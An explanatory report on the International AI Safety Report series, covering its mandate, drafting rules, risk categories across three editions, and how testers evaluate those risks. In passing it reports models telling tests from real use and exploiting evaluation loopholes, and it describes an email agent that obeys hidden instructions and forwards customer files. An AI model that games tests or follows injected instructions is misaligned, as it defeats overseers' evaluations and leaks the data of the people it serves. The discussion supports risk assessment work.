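# The International AI Safety Report's risk categories and their influence on what AI systems are tested for

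## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what goes into it?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how people can manage the risks. Governments agreed to support it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. Three editions have come out: the Interim Report (May 2024), the 2025 Report (January 2025) and the 2026 Report (February 2026). All three sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

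In the same years, governments and AI companies began to test new models for dangerous abilities, often in areas that the Report also lists, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testers may have taken these subjects from the Report, its writers may have taken them from the testers, or both may have drawn on worries that were already common in 2023. How much the writers could influence anyone depends first on their mandate and rules.

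### Basic terms

The 2026 Report defines general-purpose AI as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and describes photographs, but not a program that only plays chess.

A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. AI-written scams are common, and each typically costs a victim some money. An attack with an engineered virus is far less likely but could kill a great many people, so it can be a serious risk even if it never happens. According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments at Bletchley wanted a clear account of the risks so that institutions could act in proportion to "their severity and likelihood".

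An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, researchers may give a model a known flaw in real software and count how often its first attempt at writing an attack works. This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the ability it measures could cause serious harm. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a study in which leading models' success rate on this task rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Other evaluations test for tendencies, such as deceiving the user.

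A safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI. The UK launched the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a developer's published plan for how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they cross set thresholds. Anthropic applied its own in 2025, when it released Claude 4 Opus under stricter protections because the model had become more capable in areas relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the 2026 Report, twelve companies published or updated a framework that year.

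### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 Report

The mandate dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union took part, and all welcomed the plan, according to the UK government's summary. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The planned report would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Its writers would summarise existing research "rather than producing new material", identify priorities for further research, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK commissioned Bengio as Chair and promised him a secretariat.

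Under these terms, the writers run no tests of their own, so they can describe a risk only as well as other people have measured it, and their text will tend to follow existing tests. But the terms also ask them to name research priorities, which gives them an accepted way to point out where measurements are missing.

The series began with *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) and took its present name with *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the nominating bodies for the latest edition.

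| Edition | Date | Experts | Bodies that nominated panel members | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | Seoul, May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | Paris, February 2025 |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | over 100 | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD | India, February 2026 |

The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States dropped out between the second and third rows.

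Rapid progress in AI has made it hard to keep the Report current on this timetable. Work on the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. In October 2025 he and the two lead writers of the next edition issued the first Key Update, a short supplement on new capabilities and their implications for the risks. Bengio and colleagues explained that a single annual report could no longer keep up. A second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it aimed to give decision-makers timely information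 before the next full edition.

As of early December 2026, nothing has followed the 2026 Report, and there is no public date for a third edition. The Australian Government's *First key update* (2025), a page last revised in June 2026, lists only the two supplements from 2025. Each edition has come out in time for an international AI summit. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. A third edition in the first half of 2027 would fit this pattern, but that is only an inference from the summit dates.

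### The drafting process

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short rulebook from February 2024, sets out the basic rules. It formally covered only the first two publications, but the government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still presented it as the procedure in July 2025, while work on the 2026 Report was under way.

For each edition, the Chair first appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The 2026 Report had over 30 writers, most of them from universities and research organisations, with two lead writers and three chapter leads under Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their field. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the government-nominated panel, the senior advisers (including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton), and reviewers from industry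 and civil society. Finally, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair review the comments and, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, incorporate them "where appropriate".

The panel's full name is the Expert Advisory Panel, and its members have varied backgrounds. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes both professors and serving officials. Canada had nominated its chief science adviser, the US a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, and Japan an executive of Sony. The panel is supposed to meet at least twice for each edition. Its members can influence the Report from an early stage. In the Interim Report, Bengio thanked them for first shaping its scope and then commenting on the full draft. They also undertake to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, which gives the Report a route into national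 policy even without recommendations.

AI companies began reviewing the report after the interim edition. The Interim Report's acknowledgements list four British research organisations and the UK safety institute as having provided comments, but no companies, although someone from Sony was on the panel. The 2025 Report lists 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The 2026 Report lists 18, including OpenAI for the first time. Companies whose own tests supply part of the evidence can therefore comment on the text before publication, but they cannot insist on changes.

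### Who has the last word

Formally, Bengio decides, as Chair. The rulebook gives him the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording. If the panel cannot agree, he decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report closes with a section headed "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions list no such section. The editions themselves describe a more collective arrangement, in which the independent experts who wrote the text, led by the Chair, together have "full discretion" over it.

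Governments nominate panel members but do not approve the text, which is unusual for a review of this kind. The UK government said in February 2024 that the guiding principles drew on similar initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's body for climate science, but IPCC member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. In 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one, but the edition was published anyway. Governments cannot remove a risk from the list, and they are not committed to acting on the risks it includes. A safety institute that tests for a listed risk is therefore not necessarily carrying out an agreed international programme.

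The secretariat's influence is harder to judge. In 2026 it had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio founded. Its staff collate the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits, and advise the Chair on choosing writers and making the text suitable for policymakers. None of these tasks includes deciding the content, and the UK government, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, denied that industry or government had any influence on it. That seems right as an account of formal authority. But testing AI models is a core part of the work of the institute that houses most of the secretariat, and an organisation can affect a text through suggestions and drafting help without having a vote. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

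The ban on policy recommendations limits the writers more than any reviewer does. They can report that evidence for a risk is growing or that existing tests miss something important, but they cannot tell a safety institute to test for it. Bengio does hope for a response. At the 2026 launch he told Transformer (in *Yoshua Bengio*) that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Any influence the Report has on testing must therefore come from which risks it chooses and how it describes the gaps in the evidence. This influence is hard to trace because there are no recommendations to compare with what testers later did.

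### The evidence dilemma

The Report's stated purpose is to help policymakers with what its writers call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues try to ease this dilemma, without claiming to resolve it, by setting out what is known as concretely as they can and identifying what is missing.

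Biological weapons are a good example of this difficulty. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and its ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added precautions to new models that year. None of the companies could show that its model was safe, though none had shown that it was dangerous, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Waiting for proof of danger would have meant waiting for an attack or something close to one.

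Evaluations matter so much here because they can provide evidence before a model is released to the public, but they are becoming less reliable. By the time of the 2026 Report, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if models behaved the same way in tests and in real use.

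A separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has since raised the same dilemma. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its members warned, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get firm evidence only after the chance to use it has passed. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the warning is not quite independent confirmation.

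## How does the Report divide the risks, and how has the list changed?

The 2026 Report reviews eight risks, and the evidence for them is very uneven. Reports of AI-assisted fraud are plentiful. For loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, the writers have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues sort the eight risks into three categories:

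- Malicious use: someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.
- Malfunctions: an AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways.
- Systemic risks: harm results from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

### Three routes to harm

The categories differ in how the harm comes about. Malicious use requires a person who wants to cause harm, and the AI system may work exactly as its developer intended. In a malfunction, the system goes wrong and nobody wants the harm. Systemic risks can arise without bad intent or a malfunction, because the harm adds up from many ordinary uses, each of which may be harmless or even helpful. In the 2025 Report, Bengio placed systemic risks "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models".

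Each type of risk calls for a different assessment. To judge a risk of malicious use, an assessor has to estimate what attackers want and what money, skills and computing power they have, as Bengio pointed out in the Interim Report. To judge a risk of malfunction, the assessor has to examine how the system behaves with users who mean no harm. Systemic risks depend on how many people and businesses adopt AI and what they do with it, so studying one model is not enough.

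The categories do not show how severe, likely or close a risk is. Malicious use, for example, includes both everyday scams and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that a risk's place in the chapter does not mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. The Interim Report included some risks that, on the evidence of the time, were perhaps not yet serious, because Bengio wanted a comprehensive overview. A safety institute therefore cannot tell from the list which risks to prioritize.

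### Four cases

An example of malicious use is a criminal cloning the voice of a company's chief executive and phoning the finance department to request a transfer. The software produces a convincing voice, as its developer intended, but the criminal uses it for fraud. Such frauds have cost companies millions, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A tenant asks a chatbot about eviction law, gets an answer containing false statements, and acts on it. Neither the tenant nor the developer meant harm, so this is a malfunction. Bengio noted in the 2025 Report that users are often unaware of a product's limits, sometimes because of misleading advertising. The fault can therefore lie partly in how a company sells the system.

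The loss of writing work to chatbots is a systemic risk, because it can happen even when no client misuses the chatbot and it does what they ask. For example, thousands of small businesses might use a chatbot for their brochures instead of hiring a freelance writer. The 2025 Report cites a study of one online labour market which found that, four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted there by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

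The last case is harder to classify. A company lets an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, answer its email and read its customer files. A criminal sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them and forwards the files. The criminal's intent makes this malicious use, but the agent also malfunctioned, because the company never wanted it to take orders from strangers. The 2025 Report mentions attackers who hijack agents, but as a difficulty for risk management, not as a risk in any of the three categories. The leak is arguably systemic too, since Bengio listed privacy under that heading and included both accidental leaks and deliberate violations.

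Bengio and colleagues accept such overlaps, writing that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and presenting them as a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. Some of their sections cover more than one category. The 2026 section on influence and manipulation is listed under malicious use but also covers harms that nobody intends, such as dependence on AI. The Interim Report's section on cyber offence mentions coding assistants that accidentally introduce security flaws, which is a malfunction. Under market concentration, Bengio described how a bug in one widely used system could disrupt hospitals or banks simultaneously, in which case widespread adoption turns a malfunction into a danger to society.

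Such overlaps do little harm in a review, because one section can refer to another, but they make it harder to compare the Report with a testing agenda. For example, a test of whether a model resists hidden instructions could be counted under malicious use or under malfunctions, and the choice changes the total for each category.

### The three lists

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report each cover thirteen risks: four from malicious use, three malfunctions and six systemic risks. The 2026 Report covers eight: four from malicious use, two malfunctions and two systemic risks. The table follows each report's section titles.

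| Category | Interim Report (May 2024) | 2025 Report (January 2025) | 2026 Report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
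| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
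| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement | Dropped |
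| Systemic risks | – | – | Risks to human autonomy |
| Outside the three categories | Cross-cutting risk factors | Impact of open-weight models | – |

Some of the new names reflect a change of scope. "Dual use science", meaning research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, covered only biology in practice. Bengio explained that there was too little scientific work to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. The 2025 Report added chemical weapons, but neither it nor the 2026 edition has a section on radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 Report also dropped "public opinion" from the title of its section on manipulation, which widened from political campaigns to people's beliefs and behaviour in general.

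The Interim Report included a malfunction category called "product functionality issues", which was largely about people misunderstanding a product and using it for unsuitable purposes. Later editions renamed the category to emphasize the system's own unreliability. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were particularly concerned about agents, because they act on their own and people have less chance to intervene before a failure does damage.

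The only new entry is human autonomy, which the Report defines as people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The Report cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. It also discusses "AI companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of these users show patterns of increased loneliness and less social contact.

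The list has shrunk from thirteen entries in the 2025 Report to eight. Malicious use made up less than a third of the entries in 2025 and now makes up half, while systemic risks fell from six entries to two. Of the original six systemic risks, only the labour market remains.

The 2026 Report only partly discloses what it left out. A footnote on scope gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues from the previous edition that the new one does not address. The sections on market concentration and the research divide (the concentration of AI research and development in a few Western countries and China) are also gone, but the footnote does not mention them, so a reader has to compare the contents pages to notice.

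In a note at the end of the Interim Report, Bengio named two of the omitted topics, the global AI divide and the environment, as ones the next edition should treat in more detail. The 2025 Report did so for the environment, giving it eleven pages, more than any other risk in that edition. The edition published thirteen months later dropped the section.

Some of the 2025 material now appears in other parts of the Report. The 2026 Report still says that AI computing may soon use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland, but it treats this as a possible limit on progress instead of an environmental harm. It also says that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This gap would have supported a section on global inequality in 2025, but is now background on adoption.

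### Conditions that affect several risks

The Interim Report separates its thirteen risks from cross-cutting risk factors, which are conditions that make many harms more likely without being harms themselves. Greater autonomy is an example. When an AI system needs less human oversight, accidents become more likely and criminals can automate more of their work. Autonomy also matters for loss of control, so listing it under a single risk would leave out its other effects.

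The Interim Report describes seven technical factors:

- People can use general-purpose AI in so many ways that nobody can test them all.
- Developers understand little about how their models work internally.
- Systems may pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
- A faulty system can reach a very large number of users quickly.
- Methods of risk assessment are immature and take much effort and expertise.
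- Developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in all circumstances.
- Some developers are working on systems that act with increasing autonomy.

The Report adds four societal factors. Developers who compete for customers may have little incentive to invest in safety. Regulators struggle to keep pace with the technology. A lack of transparency makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm. It is also very difficult to track how people train, deploy and use models.

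The 2025 Report moved most of this material to the chapter on risk management, under general challenges, and the 2026 Report keeps it there. The move partly makes sense, because weak testing methods make risks harder to manage. But someone who reads only the chapter on the risks themselves no longer learns that competition and poor tests can make almost every listed risk worse.

The 2025 Report's risk chapter added a section on open-weight models. Developers of these models let anyone download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Outside researchers can then study the model and find its flaws, but criminals can also use it where the developer cannot monitor them. The developer cannot undo the release, because people will have made copies. Bengio gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, one of the most capable open-weight models of its day, which fits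 on a USB stick.

Openness can thus raise one risk and lower another, which is a good reason not to list it as a fourteenth risk. The 2025 Report records wide agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a closed model or a search engine, but it may add a lot if closed models refuse and the open one can be stripped of its safeguards. The 2026 Report also moved the section on open-weight models to the chapter on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues stress that such models cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

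### Why the 2026 Report covers less

The 2026 Report covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio says in the foreword that the change followed extensive consultation, and gives two reasons for it.

There are two reasons for the Report's narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues argue that the evidence dilemma is worst "where scientific understanding is thinnest", so a rigorous review helps policymakers most there. A narrower Report also complements assessments of AI's broader effects, in particular those of the UN's scientific panel.

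The 2026 edition also draws support from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The declaration singled out safety risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The original mandate was for a report on frontier AI, so the 2026 edition arguably returns to that mandate. However, the edition acknowledges that the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

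Uncertainty does not explain the new list very well. In the 2025 Report, Bengio named several harms that were already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and violations of privacy. The 2026 Report kept all of these except bias and privacy. Yet the 2025 Report had listed basic open questions about privacy, such as how much of their training data models memorise and how likely they are to repeat it to users.

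Division of labour fits the pattern better, since bias and privacy are among the concerns that the writers wanted to leave to others. But the timing weakens this explanation. The UN panel's preliminary report came out five months after the narrower Report, so in February policymakers lost part of one assessment before the other was available.

A list of eight risks that makes the gaps in the evidence clear may also be more useful to testers than a longer list that omits them. In 2024 Bengio wrote that the short time available had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", and warned of a trade-off between breadth and depth. The 2026 Report added forecasts of AI capabilities, scenarios for 2030, and a discussion of evidence gaps in every section.

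### The case for breadth

The Interim Report records two objections by Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. Both date from 2024, before the narrowing, and bear on what the Report should cover.

Seoighe's first objection was that the tone seemed "excessively negative". Although the text stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, Seoighe thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, and that this could weaken the Report's effect on policymakers.

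Seoighe also asked that later editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from both a technical and a "socio-technical" perspective. A socio-technical perspective considers the technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Seoighe wanted these editions to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce societal risk, as well as human-rights assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on people's rights before it is developed and deployed. The absence of these assessments was, in Seoighe's words, "a significant omission".

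The 2025 Report did a little of this. Bengio linked job losses to the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and fake compromising images to the right to protection from attacks on one's honour and reputation. These references to rights concern particular harms and fall well short of a method for assessing effects on rights in advance. The request for regulatory approaches was bound to be difficult because the writers are not allowed to recommend policies, although they could describe the options without choosing between them.

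The 2026 narrowing took the Report further from Seoighe's position by removing the sections on bias and privacy, two of the areas where AI most directly affects people's rights. The effect on tone is less clear. The new list gives more weight to attacks and loss of control, which may make the outlook seem worse, but the 2026 Report explicitly warns against treating every listed risk as likely or severe.

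A stronger argument for breadth is that the dropped risks affect the ones that remain. For example, the Interim Report's discussion of risk factors mentions research showing that chatbots are more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. The underrepresentation of a language, which looks like a fairness problem, also gives criminals a way around a model's safeguards. A tester who thinks only about malicious use and works only in English could miss this weakness.

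Copyright is similarly connected to safety. The 2025 Report explains that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from disclosing their training data. Without that data, outside researchers find it harder to check a model for risks. An edition without a section on copyright has less room to explain this obstacle.

Separating the subjects may also reinforce a split among researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. Ethics researchers have long studied injustice and harms that are already visible, while safety researchers have mainly tried to anticipate the risks of more capable systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against dividing the work so that one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Problems that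 belong to both can then be overlooked.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classified 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as attempts to bridge the two fields. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility between the camps, because a paper receives the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which is normal in specialised research. But their results show that few researchers cover both subjects together, so a broad international review could do so where the ordinary literature rarely does. They do not discuss the Report, so applying their findings to it is an inference.

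In a foreword to the 2026 Report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which hosted that year's summit, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential. The 2026 edition no longer included the section on the research divide, which had covered the unequal distribution of computing power as a main theme.

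On balance, the narrower scope is reasonable as long as another body covers the dropped risks and the two compare findings. The most is lost where a dropped risk overlaps with a remaining one, such as weaker safeguards in some languages, because each body can assume the other is handling the problem.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, also uses the term "systemic risk", but gives it a different meaning. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote the legal definition. It has three elements:

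- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a developer to the companies that build products on its model and on to their customers.

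The Report groups risks by how the harm arises, while the EU defines systemic risk by how large the harm is, how far it can spread and whether it comes from the abilities of the most powerful models. For example, a terrorist using a chatbot to develop a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the EU definition, and the introductory part of the Act explicitly names biological risks. The Report classes this as malicious use because the harm comes from one person's intent. Loss of control is also a systemic risk under the EU definition, but the Report classes it as a malfunction.

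The contrast is less sharp for risks that the Report calls systemic. The Report includes the fall in freelance writers' earnings among these, but it may not qualify under the EU definition. Many cheap models of modest ability can write a brochure, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. A sudden loss of jobs caused by the most advanced models might qualify.

Both full editions warn that "systemic risk" has two meanings, the 2025 Report in a note at the start of its section on systemic risks and the 2026 Report in a footnote. The difference matters when comparing the Report's categories with testing, because a company that tests for "systemic risks" under EU law may focus mostly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, none of which the Report puts in its systemic category.

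Systemic risk has an older meaning in finance, where, as Uuk and colleagues point out, it usually refers to the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. The Report's closest equivalent was its section on market concentration and single points of failure, which the 2026 edition omits.

Uuk and colleagues adopted the EU definition and looked for everything that academic authors had described as a large-scale risk from AI. They started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 and arrived at thirteen categories, the same number as in the first two editions of the Report:

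- control
- democracy
- discrimination
- economy
- environment
- fundamental rights
- governance
- harms to non-humans
- information
- irreversible change
- power
- security
- warfare

The lists are the same length by coincidence, because they follow different principles. The taxonomy classes control, security and warfare as systemic risks, while the Report divides the same dangers between malfunctions and malicious use. The taxonomy counts failures of governance as a risk, whereas the Interim Report treated slow regulation as a factor that made other risks worse. The taxonomy also has a separate category for fundamental rights, which the Report has never had. It includes harm to animals and the development of AI capable of suffering, and no edition of the Report has had a section on either.

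Discrimination, environment and power correspond closely to sections that the Report had in 2025 and lacks in 2026. The 2026 Report is therefore narrower than the academic debate, and its writers must have known this. Three of the taxonomy's eight authors, Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, also worked on the 2026 Report, Prunkl as one of its two lead writers. This does not show that the writers were wrong to remove the sections, because Uuk and colleagues record what the literature discusses without judging which risks are plausible, and their first version rests on a rapid reading of the 86 documents.

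## Which of the listed risks can be tested on a model?

Before a model is released, testers can check it at least partly for six of the eight risks in the 2026 Report: the four risks of malicious use and the two malfunctions. Evidence about the two systemic risks (labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy) comes mainly from employment records, surveys and usage data, although experiments can measure parts of them earlier.

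Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence:

- A capability test measures what a model can do at its best.
- An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it.
- A propensity test measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it makes up facts or evades supervision.
- Field data record what happened once people began to use the model.

| Risk | What a test can measure | Before release? | What stays unknown |
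|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Whether people mistake fakes for the real thing | Yes | How often criminals use fakes, and the damage |
| Influence and manipulation | How far opinions move after contact with AI text | Yes, with volunteers | Whether the effect holds outside a study |
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can find flaws or take over a simulated network | Yes | Results against active defenders, number of attacks |
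| Biological and chemical risks | Specialist knowledge, and how much a novice gains from AI help | Knowledge yes, novice trials rarely | Whether the help would carry over to a real weapon |
| Reliability challenges | Error rates on set tasks | Yes | Errors in uses that nobody tested |
| Loss of control | Relevant abilities, and behaviour in staged situations | Partly | Behaviour outside tests, and how much access people will grant |
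| Labour market impacts | Performance on work tasks | Only as a proxy | Jobs and wages |
| Risks to human autonomy | Over-reliance in short experiments | Partly | Long-term effects on skills and relationships |

### Help for an attacker

Cyberattacks are the easiest of the eight risks to test. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched real software for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some that nobody had planted. That result is now dated, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and by 2026 models could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

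In one of these ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that the network was small and undefended, and that the model started with access to it. A later, harder range had stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12.

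AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what an attacker could do after getting round them, not what the public versions will do. Real targets may also be better protected than those in the test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but did not break into any fully hardened target. A perfect score also doesn't predict how many attacks there will be. Recorded attacks have risen, but Bengio and colleagues note that better detection could account for some of the rise.

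Still, this kind of test has large practical advantages. A computer can check whether the model reached its target, testers don't need to recruit volunteers, and the results can arrive in time to affect a release. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework.

The gap between what a test measures and what an attacker would need is much wider in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That result did not show whether such a model would enable a beginner to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

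Two studies from 2026 suggest different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Access to LLMs raised accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, the average score was 0.277 with LLMs and 0.051 without them.

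The other study, run by the research group Active Site, took place in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to an AI group or an internet-only group and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on the production of a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). Among those who stayed for the full study, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the internet-only group. The groups did not differ significantly on the other tasks.

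The trial shows that a large advantage in answering questions need not lead to an equally large advantage in the lab, where a beginner also needs manual skill. It does not prove that AI is no help, because so few people finished in either group that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025.

Even a clear uplift would not translate directly into a risk estimate. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Their estimate is an informed guess about obstacles the trial does not cover. According to Bengio and colleagues, treaties and security laws lead researchers to use harmless substitute tasks,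 and governments classify much of the relevant data. An eight-week trial, plus planning and analysis, is also hard to fit in before a release.

### Persuasion and fakes

Researchers test a model's influence by asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read the model's text or talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this for policy issues with 76,977 participants, whose agreement moved by about 12 percentage points. Across the 17 models they compared, persuasiveness rose by around 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. A developer could run a smaller version of this experiment before releasing a model.

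A change of opinion is not necessarily manipulation, which makes manipulation hard to test for. Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 people talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. Three exchanges reduced their belief by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. Most people would regard that as a benefit, but the score does not distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation.

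Outside the laboratory, a propagandist has to get people's attention, which often costs more than producing the text, and those people also hear competing views. In the data that Bengio and colleagues cite, only around 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. The experiments therefore measure what persuasion could achieve with a captive audience, and probably overstate its present effect on the public.

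Tests of fake content have a similar limit. In one experiment described in the 2026 Report, people who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took it for a human 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. These figures help explain why a voice scam can work, but they don't show how many scams there are.

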